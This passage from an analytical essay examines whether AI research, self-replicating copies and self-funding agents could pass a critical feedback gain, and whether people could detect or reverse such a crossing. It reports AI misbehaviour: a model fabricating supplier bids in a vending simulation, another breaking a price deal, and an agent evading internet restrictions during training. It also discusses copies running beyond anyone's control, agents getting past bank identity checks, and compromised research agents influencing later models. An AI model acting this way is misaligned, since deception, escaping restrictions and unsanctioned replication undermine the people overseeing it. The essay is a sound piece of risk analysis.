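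AI companies are in a similar loop on a far larger scale, since revenue from today's models helps pay for the computing power needed for the next ones. But people at these companies sign the contracts and decide how much to reinvest, while an AI agent funding its own growth would have to do this itself.

### The self-funding condition

An agent's gain is the number of dollars it earns for each dollar it costs to run. An agent that costs $40 a day and earns $36 has a gain of 0.9, so its savings last ten times as long as they would with no income. Savings of $1,000 would run out after 250 days instead of 25.

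If the agent earns $44 a day, the gain is 1.1 and $4 is left over. Suppose a new copy costs $120 to set up and the copies pool their surplus. Thirty copies can then pay for one new copy a day, so the population grows by a thirtieth each day and doubles in about three weeks.

| Daily earnings | Gain | Left over each day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.5 | −$20 | $1,000 of savings lasts 50 days |
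| $36 | 0.9 | −$4 | $1,000 of savings lasts 250 days |
| $40 | 1.0 | $0 | The agent keeps running but can't expand |
| $44 | 1.1 | $4 | Numbers double in about 21 days |
| $60 | 1.5 | $20 | Numbers double in about 4 days |

If nobody shuts copies down, the set-up cost changes how fast the population grows but not the critical point. If people do shut copies down, each copy also has to pay for its replacement before it is shut down. A copy that saves $4 a day for 20 days has only $80 of the $120 it needs for a replacement, so its reproduction number is 0.67 even though its gain is 1.1.

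A small change in the market can also stop the growth. If competition among the copies cuts each one's daily earnings by 10%, from $44 to $39.60, each copy loses 40 cents a day. Copies of one model would compete with each other because they all offer the same work. If every 100 extra copies lowered their pay by 1%, expansion would end at about 900 copies.

The price of computing power has historically fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. If the whole $40 were rent for computers, that increase would raise it to $52 and reduce a gain of 1.1 to 0.85.

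Todd expects the price of computing power to move towards the value of what one more AI worker could produce with it. In his figures, a leading AI chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten workers at the level of GPT-5, while American office workers typically earned about $50 an hour. If each AI worker could do $50 worth of work an hour, the chip would bring in $500 for $2 of rent, a gain of 250. That margin wouldn't last long, because other people would rent chips to do the same thing, pushing rents up and pay down until the gain was close to one. A self-funding population would have to do most of its growing before that happened.

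An agent's customers can often use the same model themselves, which limits what the agent can charge. Todd estimates that Claude Code can do a coding task for $0.30 that would cost $30 if a person did it. A client who knows this has little reason to pay an agent $30, although at that price the agent could fail 99 times out of 100 and still break even. A freelance-work benchmark that values each completed job at what clients paid a person would therefore overstate what an agent could earn. To estimate an agent's net earnings, the benchmark would need to use the price clients would pay an AI system and account for the cost of failed attempts and the time spent finding work.

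### What agents have earned so far

Much of the public evidence on AI-run businesses comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the startup's simulation, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers are hostile, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

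Claude Opus 5 set a record in the summer of 2026 with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Even if none of that was starting money, that is about $31 per simulated day, less than the $40 running cost in the example. Any actual gain would also depend on the cost of running the model for a simulated year, which involves processing many millions of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Opus 5 also fabricated bids from suppliers, which could lead to lawsuits and lost accounts outside a simulation.

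In that test, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and all three could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition like this would lower the earnings of a population of agents, though copies of a single model might keep an agreement more easily than these three rivals did.

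Real businesses have been harder for agents. In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let an agent called Claudius sell snacks and merchandise at Anthropic's headquarters. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that it lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. A pair of agents also ran a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

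The most ambitious trial is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a company credit card and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and the interior design and hired two people. Andon Labs' founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month ($270,000 in total) and helped with permits. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs is also the employees' legal employer and guarantees their pay.

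Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU that this was unlikely (*New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a September SFGate headline that described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast. If that headline is accurate, the founders were right to doubt the forecast.

Andon Labs also signed the lease for a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the first two weeks. The strong early sales are worth following up, but we would need to know the rent, wages and cost of running Mona to tell whether the café pays for itself.

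None of these trials shows an agent funding itself. In San Francisco and Stockholm, a company supplied the agent's money and put its own name on the lease, and the San Francisco agent spent from a card that the company could cancel. An agent working alone would need someone to hold an account for it, or would have to get past a bank's identity checks.

A shop is also an expensive business for an AI agent to run. Luna's rent is nearly $250 a day, and it has two employees. An agent that sold software or answered customer emails would need neither a shop nor employees, so Luna's losses don't rule out that an online agent could fund itself. The founders think better models could eventually make the shop profitable, and they plan to switch Luna to new ones as they come out. Those upgrades would come from AI companies' research rather than Luna's earnings.

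### When revenue buys computing power

Anthropic's share offering prospectus, published in October 2026, shows that the company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, about 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025. Its spending on computing power and infrastructure grew much more slowly, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

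The filing also shows the $80.7 billion net loss in the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), but most of that loss has little to do with whether the business pays for itself. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could exchange for shares, and the notes rose in value with the company's valuation. Accounting rules count that increase as a $72.4 billion loss, although no cash left the company. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, and Anthropic made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion from April to June.

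Sacra, which analyses private companies, provides figures for the third quarter. Together with the first-half figures, they show roughly how Anthropic's revenue changes as it spends more on computing power. The last column divides each quarter's rise in revenue by its rise in computing costs.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Added revenue per added dollar |
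|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | – |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 | $3.10 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 | $1.30 |

The figure in the last column is the closest to a gain because it covers additional spending. It fell by more than half in one quarter. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing power, so rising chip prices weaken the company's loop just as they would an agent's.

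These are still poor estimates of the gain. Revenue also has to pay for staff and other costs, so only part of each added dollar can go toward more computers. Some of the computing power trains models that will earn money only in later quarters, so the true figure would be higher. Some of the new revenue would have come without the extra spending, because demand was already growing or researchers had improved the algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026) notes the slower third quarter in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* but believes growth was probably picking up again in the fourth.

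### How much comes from investors

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that it could not have paid for its own growth. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, based on a statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Revenue therefore covered about 38% of costs. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

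Anthropic has relied less on outside money for its running costs. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. But its commitments to buy computing power far exceed its income. Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash and nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a figure of $441 billion in connection with the company's commitments, which is still more than six years of revenue. When Anthropic filed, the press expected the share offering to raise as much as $100 billion.

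Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest can come back to them as sales. Other companies raise outside money to build or rent the chips themselves. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* mentions Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX leases AI chips and servers from the investment firm Apollo.

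Revenue has been growing faster than the supply of computing power. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, while the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's revenue grew 4.7-fold a year and its costs 3.3-fold, the share of its costs covered by customers would rise from 38% to 55% after one year and 78% after two, and pass 100% in the third. Neither rate is a forecast for OpenAI. Todd points out that the combined rate rose because fast-growing Anthropic became a larger part of the total, and that Anthropic may slow down now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

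Until revenue covers the costs, investors' money keeps the loop growing even though its gain is below one. Investors can withdraw that support quickly. In October, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after seeing some of its finances. A lower valuation makes new computers more expensive for Anthropic to finance, but doesn't affect the ones it already has.

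Investors are also paying for the research loop. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to make "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, the core of the business. Anthropic argues in the filing that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Money speeds up AI research, and better AI brings in more money, so the two loops together could be stronger than either alone.

### Adding research and investment together

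Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine two feedback loops in one model of the economy. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more computing power, which runs more AI workers, and they raise output again.

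Growth in this model is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column the economists wrote for general readers, puts the condition in money terms. Each dollar the economy spends on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

A much simpler version with only one kind of technology shows why the loops add up. Suppose that workers receive 60% of income and owners of capital receive 40%, so that 1% more capital raises output by 0.4%. AI then takes over a share *f* of the tasks in both production and research. Computers are capital, so 1% more capital now raises output directly by 0.4 + 0.6*f* percent. It also adds *f* percent to research effort, which eventually improves technology, and output with it, by *f* × *r* percent. Here *r* is again the return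 to research. Growth is explosive if

0.4 + 0.6*f* + *f* × *r* > 1

The first two terms are the economic loop and the last is the technological loop. If *r* is 1, AI has to take over more than 37.5% of tasks. If *r* is 4, about 13% is enough. In that case the economic loop contributes 0.48 and the technological loop 0.52, so neither would come close to 1 on its own.

Davidson and colleagues model research sectors separately and estimate their returns from historical data. They also get a critical share of 13% if AI automates all sectors equally. Computing hardware matters most, because hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than research in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods.

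The effect of automation also increases as the share of automated tasks grows. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate. By the earlier formula 1 / (1 − *g*), a doubling corresponds to a gain of about one half, so the first 8 percentage points take the economy roughly halfway to the critical point and the next 5 take it the rest of the way.

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite, within six years. Automating so few tasks in other sectors can matter because fully automated software research may already be near its own critical point. Forethought, where Davidson works, estimates the return to software research at about 1.

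### What the six-year result depends on

The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it can't help predict when that will happen. It also leaves out the shortages that would appear as some kinds of work became abundant and others did not. Davidson and colleagues use a standard formula, Cobb-Douglas, in which a given percentage increase in AI work always raises output by a fixed percentage, however scarce human work becomes.

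This assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose AI does 5% of all tasks and the AI labour on them rises a millionfold. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, output roughly doubles. If tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises by at most about 11%, even if the people who did the automated tasks move to the others.

The economists agree that such bottlenecks are important and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how bottlenecks make AI-driven growth trail off. But they reply that AI could keep taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the slowdown, as in Tadepalli's result for research alone. In that case, a fixed share of 5% or 13% would no longer determine whether growth explodes.

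The model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, arguing that extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into useful tasks and combine the results. A million AI researchers might have to wait for the same experiment to finish. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, so the disagreement is mainly about timing.

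Another weak point is the estimate of historical returns to research, which Davidson and colleagues base partly on how quickly language-model training has become more efficient. If some of that improvement came from larger training budgets, as experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the estimated return to software research is too high. With a lower return, the same level of automation could be just above the critical point, where the economists themselves say output might take many decades to become infinite.

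Anton Korinek, one of the four economists, did this work at the University of Virginia and now leads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute. The economists describe their result as a statement about what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the gain of the research loop alone, and they list an estimate that includes economic feedback as future work. That estimate would have to distinguish between the revenue that additional computing power brings in and the growth that investors are paying for.

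## Is a gain above one enough for a tipping point, and would there be warning?

The loops in AI research, copying and earning money can each feed their own growth, and each has a critical point at a gain of one. These points answer two of the four questions about a tipping point. The other two are whether behaviour changes in kind beyond the critical point and whether people could undo the change.

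### Little changes at first

In the fishery, a harvest rate slightly above the critical rate cuts the stock from 4.8 units to about 0.4. The models of AI research contain no such jump. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, growth in algorithmic efficiency slows if the elasticities in their condition sum to less than one, stays steady if they sum to exactly one, and accelerates if they sum to more than one. The table compares sums close to one for a laboratory whose first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

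| Sum of elasticities | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 13.6 months | 10.7 years |
| 1.00 | 12.0 months | 10.0 years |
| 1.02 | 10.6 months | 9.4 years |

After a thousandfold improvement, the fading case (a gain of 0.98) is only about 15 months behind the accelerating one (a gain of 1.02). In the long run, however, the model produces infinitely many doublings within about 73 years at 1.02, but not within any finite time at 0.98.

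A population of copies is also small when its reproduction number is just above one. With 3,000 suitable machines and a reproduction number of 1.5, it levelled off at about 1,000 copies. At 1.05 it would level off at about 140, and at 1.01 at about 30. An agent that costs $40 a day and earns $40.40 has a gain of 1.01, and it needs 300 days to save the $120 for a new copy. If it earned $39.60 a day instead, savings of $1,000would keep it running for almost seven years. In all of these cases behaviour changes in kind at a gain of one, but the change takes a long time to show unless the gain rises well above one.

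Copies that help each other are an exception. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a group of agents shrinks if it has fewer than about 463 members and grows if it has more. If defenders then improved their systems and raised the critical size to about 2,900, a group of 500 would shrink, but a group that had already reached 5,000 would keep growing until it ran short of machines. As with the lake, the outcome depends on the starting state, which here is the group's size when the defences improve. Nobody has measured whether real agents behave this way.

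### The strict and the loose sense

A tipping point in the strict sense needs a second stable state some distance from the first, and usually hysteresis as well. Only the cooperating copies meet that standard, and only in theory. *Tipping into Confusion*, a commentary on the climate debate, defines the term more loosely, as shorthand for "complex non-linear dynamics in which feedback structures change". Any loop whose gain passes one would qualify under that definition, because small increases then compound instead of fading.

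Climate scientists disagree about whether the loose sense of "tipping point" is useful. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, complain that researchers now apply one label to ocean currents, rainforests, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. Even the original climate examples differ. Ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. Arctic summer sea ice was the first tipping point climate scientists proposed, and they now mostly reject it. Its area shrinks linearly as the pressure on the climate rises, and its loss appears to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. Melting exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight, but a feedback loop with a gain below one would still produce this pattern.

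Kopp and colleagues note that some writers speak of an "adaptation" tipping point when a danger outgrows the existing precautions, as when the sea rises higher than a protective wall can handle. The change need not be abrupt or irreversible, and it need not involve feedback. AI developers set capability thresholds in much the same way, at the level where they consider their current safeguards inadequate. Every capability threshold, including those for weapons, would therefore count as a tipping point in this sense, so the definition can't be used to distinguish the thresholds that involve feedback loops.

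Their best-known example is the collapse of a major Atlantic current. One review put the threshold somewhere between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming, but in some climate models the current collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions. Kopp and colleagues conclude that such a system can tip without having a single threshold of outside pressure. AI copies behave similarly in the birth-death model. With a reproduction number of 1.5, a line descended from a single copy dies out two times in three, so identical starting conditions can lead to no copies or to a large population. The research loop also has no single threshold of AI ability, because its gain depends on many other things too.

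The loose sense of "tipping point" is defensible for AI if readers don't take it to mean the strict one. In practice, the two differ in how much harm an overshoot does. Kopp and colleagues imagine knowing that several disasters would follow if warming exceeded precisely 1.50 °C, which might justify enormous efforts to stay at 1.49 °C. A research loop gives no comparable reason to stay below an exact threshold, since a gain of 1.02 is hardly worse than 0.98 for the first ten years. How far the gain rises above one, and for how long, matters much more.

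### Could people reverse it?

A tipping point is literally a point at which change becomes unavoidable, and Kopp and colleagues worry that the phrase creates a false sense of inevitability. The research loop is avoidable today because it runs on machines that companies control. Even thezvi, who thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, points out that the laboratories could choose to stop or others could stop them.

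Companies did interrupt training in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in a training run got round restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It released GPT-6.2 less than two months later.

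A pause stops the growth but doesn't reduce the gain. In Burtsev's basic model, the pace of research doesn't affect the gain, and a small lead stays the same size if research stops. When research resumes, the gain is the same as before unless the company has used the time to change how it works. The company also keeps the ability it had already gained, which is harder to reverse than the growth because even if the company deletes a model, its staff will remember what they learned from building it.

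Competition makes even the growth harder to stop. In the earlier example, two laboratories have a joint gain of 1.1, but each has a gain of only 0.7 alone. If the first pauses, small leads at the second fade during the pause. But if the second has a gain of 1.1 by itself, it keeps accelerating, and the first is behind when it resumes work.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of pressure to make developers automate their research as fast as they can, even if they dislike the effects. Their report draws on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. As ETV Bharat noted, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down during METR's review, which later found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Contracts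 add to the pressure because companies that owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power have to pay even if they aren't training anything.

A company might also stop too late to restore its earlier position. Research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026) that someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems. Switching the agent off would not remove its influence from models it had already helped to build. The company would have to return to a model from before the compromise, so it would need to know when the compromise happened. Toner and colleagues expect that to get harder, since automated research would leave people fewer readable records and less time to read them.

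Nobody could switch off copies of a model running outside anyone's control. Even a pause at every AI company would not affect a model already running on thousands of other people's machines. If those copies could do useful AI research, the research loop would continue outside the companies. But their experiments would need a great deal of computing power, which is much harder to hide than a few running copies. Self-funding agents would be easier to stop, at least while they depend on banks, which can freeze their accounts.

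### Weak and strong recursion

A distinction drawn in the debate over METR's findings seems to offer a simpler test. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to making better versions of itself, as iron tools were for making more iron. In "strong recursion", it plans and builds its successor on its own. On this view, AI research today is weak recursion, which could still speed up progress and increase some risks a great deal. It also holds that strong recursion would be new in history and would take control away from people.

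The description of today's research is right. According to Sarma and colleagues, no AI system disclosed by a company sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. In a recent experiment described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they didn't use feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

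However, the distinction is not a reliable test for a critical point. As earlier examples showed, progress can accelerate while people still do part of the research, and it can fade when AI does all of it. Autonomy describes who does the research, but the gain depends on how much further improvement that research brings.

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, an older essay on LessWrong, uses "strong" to mean something closer to gain. In its example, a man who earns $100,000 a year buys a single bond that pays him another $500 a year. He thinks he has discovered recursion because his earnings have raised his earnings, but he spends the $500, so his income stays at $100,500. To get strong recursion, he would have to keep reinvesting a share of whatever he earned, so that any extra money raised his later income too. The recursion would be strong even though he made all of these decisions himself.

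This is a better test of feedback, but it doesn't locate the critical point for acceleration. Someone who always reinvests the same share at the same interest rate gets steady compound growth, which Cunningham and colleagues would class as the borderline case, a sum of exactly one. His growth would accelerate only if the interest rate rose with his wealth.

The difference between weak and strong recursion matters for reversibility. In weak recursion, people still choose the research directions and approve the results, so they can notice a problem and stop. If AI systems did all of this, as in strong recursion, people might still be able to cut the power, but they would know less about when to do it.

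Salvaggio doubts that a closed loop would improve anything for long. He compares it to a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the sound turns into a howl. The comparison is more apt than he may have intended, because a microphone howls when the loop's gain is above one, and what grows need not be useful. A research loop could likewise keep getting better at problems a computer can mark, the kind of task METR's main index covers, but improve much less at choosing which problems to work on.

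### Slow recovery as a warning sign

An early warning would be valuable if the crossing is smooth and companies can stop. In theory, one warning sign in many kinds of system is slower recovery from disturbances. This happens near a critical point because the forces pushing the system back nearly cancel those pushing it further away. Ecologists can look for this in long records of a lake or a population, as fluctuations that become larger and last longer.

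In AI research, the disturbance would be a small lead, such as one from a lucky discovery, and recovery would mean a return to the course the laboratory would otherwise have followed. Burtsev gives an approximate formula for how fast such a lead grows or fades when the recursive reproduction number R_AI is close to one:

rate = *v*σ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + *v*σR_AI τ)

Here *v* is the pace at which ability rises, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. The product *v*σ is the rate at which a lead would fade if AI gave no help. Suppose *v*σ is 0.5 a year, τ is half a year and R_AI is 0.5. The lead then changes at a rate of −0.25 / 1.125, or about −0.22 a year. It takes about 4.5 years (1 / 0.22) to shrink to 37% of its original size, which is a common measure of recovery time.

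The last column of the table shows what happens to a one-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index over three model generations of 20 weeks each.

| R_AI | Yearly rate | What happens to a small lead | What is left of one point after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.22 | Shrinks to 37% in 4.5 years | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | −0.04 | Shrinks to 37% in 24.5 years | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0 | Stays the same | 1.00 |
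| 1.2 | +0.08 | Doubles in 9 years | 1.09 |

Recovery time does increase, from 4.5 years to 24.5. But after more than a year of observation, a loop with a gain of 0.9, below the critical point, and one with a gain of 1.2, above it, differ by only 0.14 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by one point. Even with far more data than three models provide, METR could only place Anthropic's speed-up factor between 1.5 and 2.8.

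Observing more generations would help, but very slowly. At an R_AI of 0.5, about 92% of a lead survives each generation, and at 0.9 about 98% does. By the usual formula for sampling error, an observer would need roughly 140 generations to tell these two apart with reasonable confidence, or about 55 years at 20 weeks per generation. That time depends on *v*σ, which nobody has measured. If *v*σ were 2 a year, the observer would still need about 18 years. With the values Burtsev uses at the start of his simulations, *v*σ is only about 0.08, and recovery at an R_AI of 0.5 would take 24 years.

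The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that R_AI stays constant, when it could rise from 0.5 to 1.2 before a single disturbance had faded. Recovery is also harder to measure in a laboratory than in a lake, which has a normal state to return to. A laboratory's normal course keeps changing and can't be observed. Each new model brings a new budget, data and staff along with any lucky discovery, so no one can tell where the laboratory would have been without the discovery.

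Slow recovery would be more useful for detecting copies. In the example where each copy starts another every 20 days, suppose someone releases a batch and then stops. If the copies run for 10 days on average, the population falls to 37% of its size in 20 days. The same fall takes 60 days if they run for 15 days, and more than a year if they run for 19. Investigators could see the difference within months if they could find the copies.

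Other evidence may also fail to settle the matter for AI research in time. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected an explosion and those who expected a plateau could both explain the same observation without changing their minds. When AI struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a basic limit on its intelligence, while those expecting an explosion could see a software problem that would soon disappear. If AI took over more research tasks, this could look like the start of an acceleration to those expecting an explosion, but those expecting a plateau could reply that these were the easy tasks.

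METR's experience at Anthropic supports this caution. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress in the next 12 months. But METR has no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. The public may see even less than METR did. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will not happen as one recognisable event and will be almost entirely out of public view.

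### Measuring the loop directly

Researchers could measure the links in each loop directly instead of looking for indirect signs. Burtsev argues that the best signal is whether each increase in AI's research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one. The table lists what researchers would need to measure to check this for the research loop, and the equivalent for the loops involving copies and money.

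| What to measure | How | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Divide growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort | Companies' spending on staff, experiments and running AI |
| Response of research effort to capability | Give randomly chosen researchers a slightly better model | Any such trial |
| Response of capability to efficiency | Test new algorithms in models of several sizes | Tests on large, recent models |
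| Share of AI contributions that reach the next model | Trace improvements from proposal to finished model | Systematic records open to outsiders |
| Cycle length | Time the gap between an improvement and the better research it allows | Dates for unreleased models |
| Exchange between laboratories | Estimate how much one laboratory's discovery speeds up another | Any direct estimate |
| Copies per copy | Count the new running copies each copy starts before shutdown | How often copies find suitable machines |
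| Earnings per dollar of cost | Keep full accounts for an agent, including failed work | Agents that pay all of their own costs |

Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up the most detailed list of data for AI companies to publish. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending is split among inputs, and how much AI contributes directly, such as its share of technical advances.

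For the first, they want the computing power that companies have used to train models since 2024, including the later stages of training, and estimates of efficiency at several scales. For the second, they want yearly research spending, with separate figures for staff, data, experiments and running AI. Staff figures should separate researchers from engineers and senior from junior staff. Each company should also publish a price index for its own research, because salaries rise while the price of computing power usually falls.

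The calculated return to research depends heavily on how spending is divided, because research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their share of spending. Suppose that in one year staff double, computing power for experiments triples, and the amount of AI that the company runs for research grows tenfold, while algorithmic efficiency triples. If staff, experiments and running AI account for 30%, 60% and 10% of spending, effort grows about 3-fold and the return is 1. If the shares are instead 30%, 40% and 30%, effort grows 3.8-fold and the return is only 0.82. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would then have to add about 19% to research effort, instead of 15%, for the loop to reach its critical point.

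Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the right answer only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. When that rate is rising, the latest growth in efficiency doesn't yet reflect the full effect of the extra research effort, so the method underestimates the return. Cunningham and colleagues list a method for such periods of acceleration as future work.

They suggest measuring AI's direct contribution by testing AI systems on real training problems and comparing what a company gets for its money from AI alone, from people alone and from both together. They also suggest interviewing staff about where AI still falls short. Toner and colleagues propose simpler indicators, such as the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author, or the balance between human-designed and AI-designed experiments. They would also track the gap between a company's best internal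 model and its best public one. Most of these indicators show how much work AI does, so they can't replace an estimate of the gain.

Tracing which of AI's proposed improvements reach the next model would come closer to measuring Burtsev's χ, the share of the potential gain that gets through. Suppose the improvements AI proposes in three months would together raise research productivity by 10%, but those that survive testing and reach the next model raise it by 3%. χ is then 0.3. Sarma and colleagues report that no leading laboratory or chip maker systematically publishes how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas.

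Companies may refuse to publish such figures because doing so would help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a partial solution, since outside researchers saw the internal data and published a table of which important evidence they could and could not discuss. An auditor could go further and publish only the estimated gain and its margin of error. People on both sides of the argument might welcome that, since Naam, who puts the gain far below one, also says better data are needed.

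Any estimate of the research loop's gain would have a wide margin of error. The gain is the product of three numbers, and if each has an independent error of about 20%, the product has an error of about 35%. If the estimate were 0.8, the true gain could easily be 0.5 or 1.1. Anyone who wanted to act before the loop passed its critical point would have to act on estimates well below one, or on a clear upward trend over several estimates.

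Copies would take far less time to assess. In the birth-death model, investigators who followed about 85 copies from start to shutdown could distinguish reproduction numbers of 0.75 and 1. But they would need a representative sample, and they would tend to find the most easily detected copies first. Copies that hid better would run longer and start more copies, so the estimate would be too low.
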